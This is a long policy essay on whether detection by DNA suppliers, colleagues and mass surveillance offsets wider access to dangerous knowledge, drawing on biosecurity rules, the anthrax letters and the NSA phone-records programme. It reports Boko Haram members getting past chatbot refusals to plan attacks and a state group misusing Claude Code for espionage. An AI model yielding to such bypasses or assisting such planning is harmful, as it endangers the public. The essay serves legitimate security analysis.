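*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, hopes to see by 2030. More than 80 per cent of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the industry only just met both targets, and the second applied to the companies that screen, a randomly chosen company would have a 72 per cent chance of catching a dangerous order. By the break-even formula, going from no screening to 72 per cent would offset a roughly 3.5-fold increase in the number of able attackers, provided that all of them had to place such an order. The calculation also assumes that attackers can't tell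 how a particular company would respond, and preserving that uncertainty is another of Sentinel Bio's targets.

### Who has to screen

In April 2024, the United States made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. The framework described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required recipients to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened. A year later, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace it.

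The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its contents. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security.) The policy takes effect in phases and will apply fully from October 2027. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. In general, a benchtop synthesiser must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised.

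The 2024 framework asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. Now the organisations that run the screening software will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report any concerns they can't resolve. An agency that receives reports from many companies can look at the orders together, which is how the Cologne ricin purchases raised suspicion.

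A grantee who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to watch what their staff order.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*, presents the policy as a change from voluntary to compulsory screening. That exaggerates the difference, because the 2024 framework was already a condition of funding. But NTI points out that the earlier system relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance, whereas NIST will now write the standards and test both screeners and suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the move to verification was real progress. NIST's tests could also provide data that the detection argument badly needs, because they will involve a known number of attempts with known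 results, as GAO's undercover purchases of radioactive material did.

It is less certain whether NIST can do this in time. Its duties depend on available funding, and Endy noted that it has a lot to do quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy because it would make misuse harder, but he thought some key terms were vague and expected it to give institutions' biosafety officers much more work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Those measures would also reduce the harm from an attack whose preparation nobody noticed.

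The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later administration could revise it. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law that would apply to every supplier, whoever the buyer is. One proposal, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by all companies that sell to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Many of the companies that would have to comply support such a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 open letter calling for one. Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to support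 the law, because their competitors would face the same costs.

The European Union has proposed compulsory screening but has not brought it into force. The European Commission included the proposal in a planned Biotech Act and justified it partly on the grounds that national screening rules differed or did not exist. The regulation would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop equipment, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and other groups, wants the EU to go further, treat such products like the ingredients of illegal drugs, and require recipients to hold licences.

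The Biotech Act package consists of a regulation, which contains the screening duties, and a companion directive on genetically modified microorganisms. ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* and Save Our Seeds' *GM microbes* (2026) both report political agreement on the directive during 2026, first among ministers and then in the European Parliament. These reports are not evidence of progress on the screening duties.

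Britain relies on the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which applies to everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA in the country but creates no new legal duties. In August 2026 ministers were considering legislation, according to a Bloomberg story published in The Star as *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). One option was to amend existing law to require companies to verify that customers were legitimate and report warning signs to the authorities.

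| | Position in late 2026 | Who has to use or carry out screening | Reports to the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and their certified suppliers | Required from certified suppliers and their screeners |
| European Union | Regulation proposed | Suppliers of listed products and equipment, if it becomes law | Part of the proposal |
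| United Kingdom | Guidance, with legislation under consideration | Nobody, although guidance addresses all suppliers and users | Under consideration as a legal duty |

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may lead foreign companies to adopt screening without any treaty, because they want to keep their access to American buyers. This seems plausible for large exporters, but a company with few American customers would have less reason to screen.

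### Would colleagues notice?

A scientist with a genuine reason to order DNA might pass every check on the purchase. People who share the laboratory would have the next chance to notice something suspicious.

For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity specialists with long laboratory experience. They think biological attacks are rare because the weapons are hard to make and not very useful. An attacker can't control when or where a virus spreads, and can't easily vaccinate allies without revealing the plan. By her count, the anthrax letters of 2001 are the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s.

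Two of the experts, Matt Sharkey of RAND and Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated how many people in the United States have the resources to misuse viral genomes.

| | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | About 100,000 life sciences academics and doctoral students | 400,000–700,000 people, including industry scientists and technicians |
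| Relevant skill or knowledge | 75% have the basic skills, and about a third would work out the method | 10% could complete a difficult late step |
| Suitable equipment | 20–30% | 10% |
| Long, unsupervised access to a laboratory | No separate reduction | 1% |
| Result | 6,000–10,000 in universities, or 1.5 to 3 times as many with the private sector | 40–70 |

Multiplying Sharkey's percentages gives 5,000 to 7,500 people in universities, a little below his published range. This discrepancy is small compared with the gap between the two experts. Including the private sector raises Sharkey's estimate to between 9,000 and 30,000, while Montague's stays below 100.

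Nearly all of that gap comes from one row of the table, where Montague assumes that only one person in 100 could use a laboratory without supervision for the several hundred days he thinks the work would take. Without that reduction, his total would be 4,000 to 7,000, much closer to Sharkey's. Olvera reports that the two men disagreed about how hard the late laboratory step is and about whether people could work at night without anyone noticing. The disagreement about detection could change the answer by a factor of 100.

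Neither side had a test to settle the question. Scientists often work late, so a colleague who sees someone at a bench at midnight may not find it suspicious. But laboratories share equipment and supplies, and over several hundred days a supervisor might well ask what the work was for. The chance of being noticed would depend heavily on the laboratory. Olvera adopted the higher estimate as a rough guide to scale, which avoids relying on supervision that isn't there.

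Righetti assumed that 65 per cent of able biology PhDs would overcome the obstacles outside the science, compared with Montague's 1 per cent. Using Montague's figure would cut the baseline risk in Righetti's model from 0.15 to about 0.04 per cent a year, but would cut the risk with AI coaching only from about 1.1 to 0.9 per cent. Most of the risk in the AI scenario comes from people without doctorates, who may have no colleagues to notice them.

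Montague's estimate also depends on how long the project takes, since more people could use a laboratory unobserved for a month than for most of a year.

### The laboratory in Reedley

A private laboratory may have no supervisor outside the business. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse, which was a building violation. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory with mice and containers labelled with the names of infectious agents. A US House select committee investigated and in 2023 criticised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for declining to test the samples.

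Federal prosecutors charged the man who ran the business with offences involving medical test kits. They did not accuse him of planning an attack, so the case does not show that the authorities nearly missed a bioweapons plot. It is evidence about oversight, because the laboratory was already equipped and stocked when an official responsible for buildings discovered it.

The laboratory left a trace, a plumbing problem, and a public employee who had no reason to think about pathogens recognised that something was wrong and followed it up. Supporters of detection can fairly point out that physical work creates many such opportunities. But a tidier operator might not have had a plumbing problem, and a person working alone would need less space than a business with animals and stock. Nobody knows how many unlicensed laboratories inspectors have failed to find, so one discovery can't show whether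 they usually find them.

Reedley is also relevant to the dispute between Sharkey and Montague. Both counted people who already had access to suitable facilities, mostly through their work. People who can equip their own building don't need an inattentive supervisor, but they have to buy more equipment and be skilled enough to use it without help. Their purchases and premises are then the main things somebody could notice.

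### Failed attempts

Researchers have few biological attacks to study, so they also look at attempts to obtain the weapons. Righetti used 581 attempts from the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) database, which lists 263 of them as successful. Of the 130 attempts involving biological agents, 26 (20 per cent) succeeded, compared with 237 of the 451 attempts (53 per cent) involving other weapons.

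Individuals succeeded in 10 of 48 biological attempts, about the same rate as everyone else, who succeeded in 16 of 82. These numbers are too small and too mixed to show whether a group's greater resources make up for having more members who might give it away.

The low success rate for biological agents does not show that attackers are being caught, because an attempt can also fail when the attacker produces something harmless or loses interest. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons for years without the police stopping it.

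The effect of better information depends heavily on why attempts failed. The following table divides the 130 attempts in three invented ways, each consistent with the 26 recorded successes. The last column shows how many attempts would have succeeded if information had made every attacker technically able and the authorities had still stopped the same share of able attackers.

| Invented explanation for the failures | Technically able | Stopped by someone | Succeeded | Successes if everyone were able |
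|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every attacker was able, and the authorities stopped most of them | 130 | 104 | 26 | 26 |
| Most lacked the ability, and the authorities stopped half of the rest | 52 | 26 | 26 | 65 |
| Only the successful attackers were able, and nobody stopped them | 26 | 0 | 26 | 130 |

If the first row were accurate, giving would-be attackers like these better information would be little cause for worry. In the last row, lack of ability was the only defence, and better information would remove it. The 20 per cent success rate is consistent with both, so researchers would have to establish why each attempt failed. Court records are much more likely to explain an arrest than a quietly abandoned experiment.

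The database counts an attempt as a success if someone obtained an agent, whether or not the authorities noticed. The man in Cologne obtained ricin, but the police arrested him before he could use it. So the 26 successes may include people whom the authorities caught later, and many of the people behind the 104 failures may never have been caught. Like the collections of plots, the database also leaves out attempts that nobody noticed.

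### What the laboratory trial measured

The 2025 laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* offers better evidence about ability. Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience in the relevant techniques. Of the novices with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

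At the start of the trial, participants in the AI group could use Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. The researchers added OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 after they came out during the last weeks of the trial.

The trial also found some modest benefits that are not visible in the headline result. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 recorded steps. The researchers pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per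 cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

Newer systems have improved where the 2025 models were weak. The wrong advice in the trial was often about genetic sequences and materials. The researchers note that Biomni Lab, a later system specialised for biology, makes significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing laboratory procedures. In the more recent trial that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI gave substantial help. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models and novices in this trial, so current AI could add more than that.

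None of these results measures detection, because the researchers gave participants an equipped laboratory and a stocked inventory, and deliberately left out obtaining materials and setting up a workplace. Even a much higher completion rate would have been evidence about *s* in the earlier formula, not *d*.

Two smaller findings suggest how better advice could affect the traces an attacker leaves. Participants with AI grew cells about six days sooner than the internet group and in fewer attempts. They also asked for their first materials sooner, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Outside the trial, an attacker who chose the wrong materials would have to order again, so a model that listed the right ones the first time would give suppliers fewer chances to ask questions.

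## Which attackers leave little to notice?

Controls on precursors, radioactive sources and synthetic DNA depend on an attacker having to get something from a person who might object. People who attack with a car or a kitchen knife don't have to, and neither do staff who already work with dangerous material, most computer attackers, or armed groups that hold their own territory. The detection argument fails at a different premise in each case, and its failure isn't always a reason to restrict information.

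### Cars, knives and guns

Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. Groups often prefer simple methods because they are dependable. Someone who already owns a gun or a car has nothing left to acquire and little to practise. For such a person, the second premise, that preparation leaves traces, is false, or the only traces look like ordinary life.

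Early on New Year's Day 2025, an Islamic State supporter drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. Broekaert and Clarke note in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that he had scouted the French Quarter wearing smart glasses and rented the truck through a peer-to-peer service. People rent trucks and film the French Quarter every day, so the owner of a rented truck would need some other reason for suspicion, such as a threat the driver had made.

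Simple attacks can also be very deadly. In 2016 a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed in 2001.

But hardly anyone needs instructions to drive into a crowd. For this kind of attack, the earlier formula's *k*, the factor by which better information multiplies the number of able attackers, is close to 1. Poor detection leaves the public in danger, but it doesn't make wider access to information more dangerous. Broekaert and Clarke expect AI to make the more likely kinds of misuse, such as propaganda and planning, only moderately more severe, although they warn that small gains can add up.

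A single detection rate for simple and complicated attacks can mislead. In an invented example, a country has 30 capable attackers a year who use everyday means and 10 who make explosives. Police stop 12 of the 30 and 8 of the 10, so 20 attacks go ahead and the overall detection rate is 50 per cent. If better information doubles the number of capable bomb-makers, and police still stop 80 per cent of them, 22 attacks go ahead. Applying the overall rate to all 50 attackers would have predicted 25.

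To get back to 20 attacks, the police could stop 90 per cent of the bomb-makers, or they could stop about 47 per cent of everyday attacks instead of 40. The second may be hard, because plots planned for less than three weeks fail less often than longer ones.

### Insiders and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and media organisations in New York and Florida. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

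If the department is right, there was no acquisition stage for anyone to monitor. Ivins had made a batch of spores in 1997 and kept it in a flask at work, where he also had the equipment he needed. He was one of very few researchers in the country with the skill to make the purified material in the letters. No supplier could have reported an unusual order, and a licensing official would have seen a scientist with more than 20 years' experience working on anthrax vaccines.

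In the days before each posting, he was alone in the laboratory late at night and at weekends, which he had not made a habit of before and didn't repeat afterwards. These hours were a trace, so the second premise held, but the third failed because a scientist at his own bench alarms nobody and no one recognised what the hours meant. Investigators focused on them only after genetic tests in 2007 had led to his flask and to the few people who could reach it.

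Colleagues also had little time to become curious. Investigators treated 11 to 18 September and 1 to 8 October as the periods in which the sender could have prepared and posted the letters. Montague's low estimate of how many people could misuse a laboratory unobserved was based on a project lasting several hundred days. Ivins's case suggests that a few nights of work can go unnoticed even in a military institute, but it provides little evidence about whether most of a year's work could.

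Ivins's employer had a better chance of noticing a problem than any seller. A panel of psychiatric experts, ordered by a federal judge to review the case, concluded that his decades-long history of mental problems should have disqualified him, according to Lawfare. Good Morning America quotes the panel's finding that the information was "readily available in the medical record" had anyone pursued it. Ivins kept his laboratory access until November 2007, six years after the letters and after the FBI had searched his home. A separate federal panel recommended adding some mental-health indicators to security assessments and doing them every three years instead of every five, according to a news report carried by Rutgers New Jersey Medical School. Reading the medical record would have mattered more than more frequent assessments for someone with such a long history.

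Hindsight makes such signs look clearer than they were. The psychiatric panel knew whom the FBI blamed, whereas an employer has to judge hundreds of people who have done nothing. Suppose a check flagged one in 20 of 10,000 laboratory workers. That would put 500 people under suspicion, nearly all of them harmless. Some workers might avoid treatment to protect their jobs, which would make medical records less useful. Limiting how many people can reach the material avoids that problem. After the attacks, two security reviews examined Ivins's institute, and PBS reported that security was spotty and many people had access to anthrax.

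### How sure is the case against Ivins?

Investigators tested 947 samples collected from laboratories for four mutations shared by the spores in the letters. Eight samples had all four, according to *NRC* (National Research Council), a CIDRAP news report. Seven reportedly came from Ivins's flask, and the eighth came from another laboratory but had originated in the same flask.

The council, part of the National Academies, reviewed this work at the FBI's request. *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the council's committee agreed the genetic similarities were consistent with the FBI's account. But the committee found that the FBI had not definitively explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently in another laboratory, and that the data did not rule out other sources. The flask was not the immediate source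 of the letters, because somebody must have grown more spores from it. Problems with the sample collection also made a match weaker evidence.

One of those problems can complicate any investigation of insiders. The FBI had to ask anthrax researchers for samples, and the Justice Department says that Ivins supplied questionable ones.

The committee took no position on anyone's guilt. The FBI replied that it had never relied on science alone and pointed to the whole investigation, which also covered Ivins's hours, his emails and the envelopes. A later audit, GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), found that the FBI's contractors had generally validated their genetic tests, although the bureau lacked a common framework for developing them. CBS News reported that the auditors also took no position on Ivins's guilt. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, an FBI team recommended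 experiments in 2007 to check whether the mutations might occur outside Ivins's flask, but nobody carried them out.

These doubts concern whether Ivins was the culprit, and so whether the letters are an example of an insider attack. They don't make the argument for detection any stronger, because whoever sent the letters obtained a dangerous strain, prepared it and posted it twice without anyone intervening.

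If Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, publicly available information probably helped him little, because he already knew more about anthrax than almost any manual or chatbot could have told him. It could help insiders who have access but lack his skill much more. Righetti assumed that AI coaching would double the share of biology PhDs who could make a known virus, and some of them already work in suitable laboratories. For those people, better information could remove the main remaining obstacle, and controls on purchases would do little to expose them.

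### Cyberattacks

The first premise, that an attacker needs more than information, is weakest for cyberattacks. Malicious software can be both the instructions and the weapon, and an attacker with an ordinary computer and an internet connection may need nothing else that a seller could refuse to sell. Better information can therefore help this attacker more than it would help someone who still had to build a bomb.

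The attacker still leaves traces, but on computers. A company may see someone misusing its tools. The victim may notice a strange login, a new program or data leaving the network. The police usually don't learn of these traces until somebody reports them.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, described one such case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 it noticed suspicious activity on its service. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Over the next ten days Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate.

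By the time Anthropic detected the misuse of Claude, the group had already broken into a small number of its targets, though there was still time to interrupt the campaign. By contrast, a supplier who reports a suspicious purchase of an explosives precursor may give the police weeks to act before anyone is in danger. Anthropic could detect the misuse only because Claude is a hosted model. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, any detection would most likely have happened on the victims' networks.

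How much a victim can do depends on what the intruder wants. Someone who plans to disable a company's systems may first have to move through the network and gain more access, which gives the company's security staff several chances to respond. A ten-day investigation can prevent the damage if these steps take a month, but if they take an afternoon, it will mostly help later victims. AI that shortens these steps therefore weakens detection even when every step still leaves a record.

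In cyber defence, unlike the other cases, a software maker who learns of a flaw can fix it, and everyone who installs the update is safer from that method even if nobody finds the attacker. Information that helps an intruder can therefore also help the defender, if the defender acts on it sooner. But fixing flaws makes attacks harder without making them more likely to be noticed, so it supports wider access to information for a reason separate from detection.

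### Armed groups that hold territory

An armed group that controls territory may leave plenty of traces and still have little to fear from the police. The fourth premise fails in this case because the people who notice something can't stop it, or would risk their lives by trying.

The best recent evidence on what such groups do with AI comes from Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions in northeast Nigeria, one of which is aligned with Islamic State. The former members said both factions had set up specialist units to question chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and pass the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves.

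They described using AI to identify captured weapons, improve explosive devices, plan attacks and review what had gone wrong. One said the group had once lost 60 of the 200 fighters it sent on an operation, and had learned with AI's help that 20 would sometimes be enough. The chatbots sometimes refused sensitive requests, but members with training could often get past the refusals.

This activity left plenty to notice. Foreign operatives came to the camps to teach, and about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, describes dozens of members around a big screen while outside trainers coached them. In Europe, informants and police would have many chances to discover a gathering like that.

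The practice stage was even harder to miss. Members of the faction aligned with Islamic State used AI to learn how to jump motorcycles over the army's trenches, as they had seen in a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Eighteen deaths outside a town would bring ambulances, police and reporters. In the faction's territory, the deaths did not end the plan, and a former member told Juelich that the fighters could jump the next time they attacked.

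It is less clear how much the chatbots added. Juelich did not measure the improvement and does not claim that AI enabled any attack the factions could not have carried out without it. Her evidence is the recollections of former members, who may have credited AI with gains that came from experience or from the foreign trainers. The main points are more credible because members of two hostile factions agree on them, especially on the specialist units and the outside training. According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, most of the accounts concern 2023 and 2024, and one person could speak about 2025. The models have improved since then, and safeguards may have too.

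The factions' reported uses of AI were conventional, and none involved making a mass-casualty weapon, though some former members were open to such weapons. Freedom from the police does not guarantee success with them. Islamic State produced mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, when it held large parts of Iraq and Syria and could tax millions of people, yet its chemical weapons remained crude. Detection could not limit the group, but the difficulty of making the weapons did, so information that reduces this difficulty matters more in places beyond the reach of the police.

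The break-even formula leads to the same conclusion. If the authorities stop none of a group's capable attackers and better information doubles the number of those attackers, the authorities would have to stop half of them to keep attacks at the old level. In a war zone, that usually means military force rather than arrests. When al-Qaeda in Iraq attacked with chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, American forces and intelligence officers tried to secure the supply of chlorine and to kill or capture the bomb-makers. Tracing materials had some use even there, but an occupying army was doing it.

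Killing or capturing skilled people can set a group back for some time. Broekaert and Clarke write that the quality of Islamic State's vehicle bombs declined towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had died. A chatbot might help a unit recover some of that knowledge, but it would help less with the practical skill people gain by building and testing things. Broekaert and Clarke, drawing on earlier research, treat that skill as more valuable than written instructions. One former fighter saw AI as a partial substitute for this experience. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," he told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

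Skills learned in these places can spread to countries where the police do have control. Kempkey and colleagues argue that people gain practical experience in conflict zones that open AI channels can't give them. They cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The rise began before reports that people linked to cartels had sought drone training in Ukraine, so that training can't explain all of it. They also say that what has spread so far is human skill, not knowledge from AI. This is a problem for the detection argument because someone who trained abroad has already finished the stage with the failed trials and accidents, and the police at home can notice only the stages that remain.

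### States

Governments can hide their preparations better than any armed group because they run the police, customs service and laboratories that would otherwise detect them. A state's agent may also arrive abroad with a finished weapon, which leaves local shops with no suspicious purchase to report. In 1978 an attacker in London used an umbrella to inject the Bulgarian defector Georgi Markov with ricin, almost certainly on behalf of the KGB or an allied service.

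Other governments can watch a state's weapons programme from outside, but they can be badly wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of defectors' false claims about weapons of mass destruction, and the war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians. States need public information less than other attackers do, because they can employ their own scientists. Their programmes are therefore a reason for arms control and intelligence work more than for restricting what the public can read.

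### How long is there to act?

Detection helps most when harm comes late and somebody can still prevent it. Contagious disease is the clearest case, because a warning before release could prevent an entire epidemic, and even a warning afterwards has some value. If cases double every five days, a response that begins ten days earlier faces a quarter as many cases. The anthrax letters show that a few days can also matter a lot with a disease that does not normally spread from person to person.

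| Date in 2001 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 September | Postmark on the letters to New York |
| 4 October | Officials announce that a man in Florida has anthrax |
| 6–9 October | The sender posts the letters to the two senators |
| 15 October | Staff open one of them in a Senate office building |
| 21 October | The Postal Service closes the Brentwood mail centre in Washington; the first of two workers there dies |
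| 22 October | The second worker dies |

Doctors had mistaken the first skin infections for spider bites and other minor problems, so more than two weeks passed between the first postmark and the announcement. The sender posted the second set of letters after the news was public. Once the attack was recognised, doctors gave about 10,000 people antibiotics as a precaution, which may have kept some of them from falling ill. The two Brentwood workers still died, even though the Senate letter was opened six days before their building closed.

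A delay between an attack and its harm gives the authorities a second chance if they missed every sign of preparation. An explosion gives them no such chance, but someone who has to buy materials and build a bomb may be visible for weeks beforehand. An intruder who steals a computer file has done the harm once the file is copied, even if an alarm goes off a minute later. In a vehicle attack, bystanders may notice nothing wrong until the truck mounts the pavement.

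## Can wider surveillance find what tips and sellers miss?

Sellers have no reason to call the police about a man who already owns a truck, and the public has nothing to report when a plotter confides in nobody. Governments have tried to find such people by searching the records everyone creates in daily life, such as phone calls, payments, travel bookings and messages. Surveillance sometimes catches what sellers miss. In the Cologne ricin case, an intelligence service noticed the online orders.

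### Following a name or searching everyone

In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) distinguish two ways of using records. Subject-based analysis starts with a known person and traces links to others. Pattern-based analysis starts without a suspect and uses software to search a large collection of records for behaviour that might indicate a plot.

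Their example of the first is a search the FBI could have made before the attacks of 11 September 2001. That August, an FBI analyst realised that two men with al-Qaeda connections, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had entered the United States and that al-Mihdhar might still be there. The FBI gave the search to one agent, who had never handled a counter-terrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case. Al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego phone book. Both men had used their real names for driving licences and bank accounts, and the hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and payment cards, so finding two of them might have led to others. Jonas and Harper admit that this is easier to see in hindsight. But investigators could have followed all these leads without searching the records of people who had no connection with the two men.

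### Why an accurate test flags mostly innocent people

Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 100 of whom are plotting attacks, and a program searches everyone's records. It flags 99 per cent of the plotters and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These rates are invented and generous, but the program still flags about 50,000 innocent people along with 99 plotters, so only about one flagged person in 500 is a plotter. The problem, as with sellers' reports about household products, is that innocent people far outnumber plotters, here by about 500,000 to one.

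The same program does much better when it starts with a smaller group that contains a higher share of plotters.

| Whose records the program searches (invented figures) | People | Plotters among them | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50,000,000 | 100 | 99 | 50,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| Buyers of a restricted product | 20,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 | About 1 in 2 |
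| Contacts of known suspects | 2,000 | 40 | 40 | 2 | About 19 in 20 |

Searching only the buyers' list misses the 80 plotters who never bought the product, which is the reason for searching more widely. But a wide search finds them only if somebody can investigate the results. If investigators can look into 5,000 people a year and have no way to rank the 50,000 names, they will reach about ten of the plotters. Checking all 40 people flagged from the buyers' list would find 20.

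Wider access to dangerous information could raise the false-positive rate, because more people would read about explosives or ask an AI system about pathogens out of curiosity. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would put another 50,000 innocent people on the list.

### What bulk phone records achieved

Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' phone calls and kept them for five years. The records showed which numbers had been in contact and when, but did not include names or the content of calls. Analysts could search the records only by starting from a number they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. They could then look up that number's contacts, those contacts' contacts, and a third round beyond those.

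If each number had contact with 40 others and no contacts overlapped, a three-round search would reach about 65,600 numbers, compared with 1,640 after two rounds.

After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed the programme in 2013, intelligence agencies listed 54 cases in which they said it or a second programme had helped. Phone records played a part in 12 of them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined all 12 using classified material for its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). It sorted the cases by what the records had contributed, and some fell into more than one category.

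| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no US connection | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly contributed to discovering a plot | 0 |
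| Directly contributed to disrupting a plot | 0 |

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cab driver who had sent money to al-Shabaab, an armed group in Somalia. He was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, and his number had already come up in other open investigations.

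New America's *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a think-tank study from the same month, reached a similar conclusion from public sources. It covered 225 people charged in the United States with terrorism offences since 2001 who were linked to al-Qaeda or similar groups, or inspired by al-Qaeda. Bulk phone records had an identifiable role in starting at most 1.8 per cent of the cases, about four people. Informants, tips from local communities and targeted intelligence work started most of the cases. In Moalin's case, the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip to begin monitoring his calls, although officials had argued that the phone database saved time.

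A critic at Lawfare called the study "fatally flawed". Its figures are limited because New America could not tell what had started the investigations of 62 of the 225 people. If secret surveillance started some of those, the true share is higher than 1.8 per cent. But the board, which had access to classified files, also found little benefit from the phone records, so the case against that programme doesn't depend on New America's count.

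### Ruling people out, and insuring against a rare attack

The agencies also counted it as a success when phone records ruled out an American connection. Elisebeth Collins Cook, one of two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board who opposed closing the programme, argued that this helped investigators concentrate on more dangerous people and could also protect privacy. That helps when police are short of time. The board accepted that such "peace of mind" had value but questioned whether it justified collecting everyone's records. Investigators who already know a foreign number can ask phone companies for records of calls to and from it, although this may take days or longer and the companies had to keep records for only 18 months.

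Rachel Brand, the other dissenting member, judged the programme's benefits over a longer period. She thought its main value was having years of records immediately available if another large plot emerged, and that a lack of foiled plots so far was the wrong test. There is some statistical support for her view. A programme that stopped one plot every five years on average would still have about a one in four chance of stopping none in seven years, roughly how long this one had run.

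The board, though, doubted that the programme would help when it was needed. It gave no warning of the 2009 plot against the New York subway, the attempted bombing of an airliner that Christmas or the failed car bomb in Times Square. Brand believed that such call records could have helped prevent the 2001 attacks. Al-Mihdhar had phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego, and the NSA had listened in without knowing where he was. The board replied that the government knew the Yemen number and could have asked for records of calls to it. Both members who wanted to keep the programme still supported limits on it, including an end to the third round of contacts.

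### Targeted collection did better

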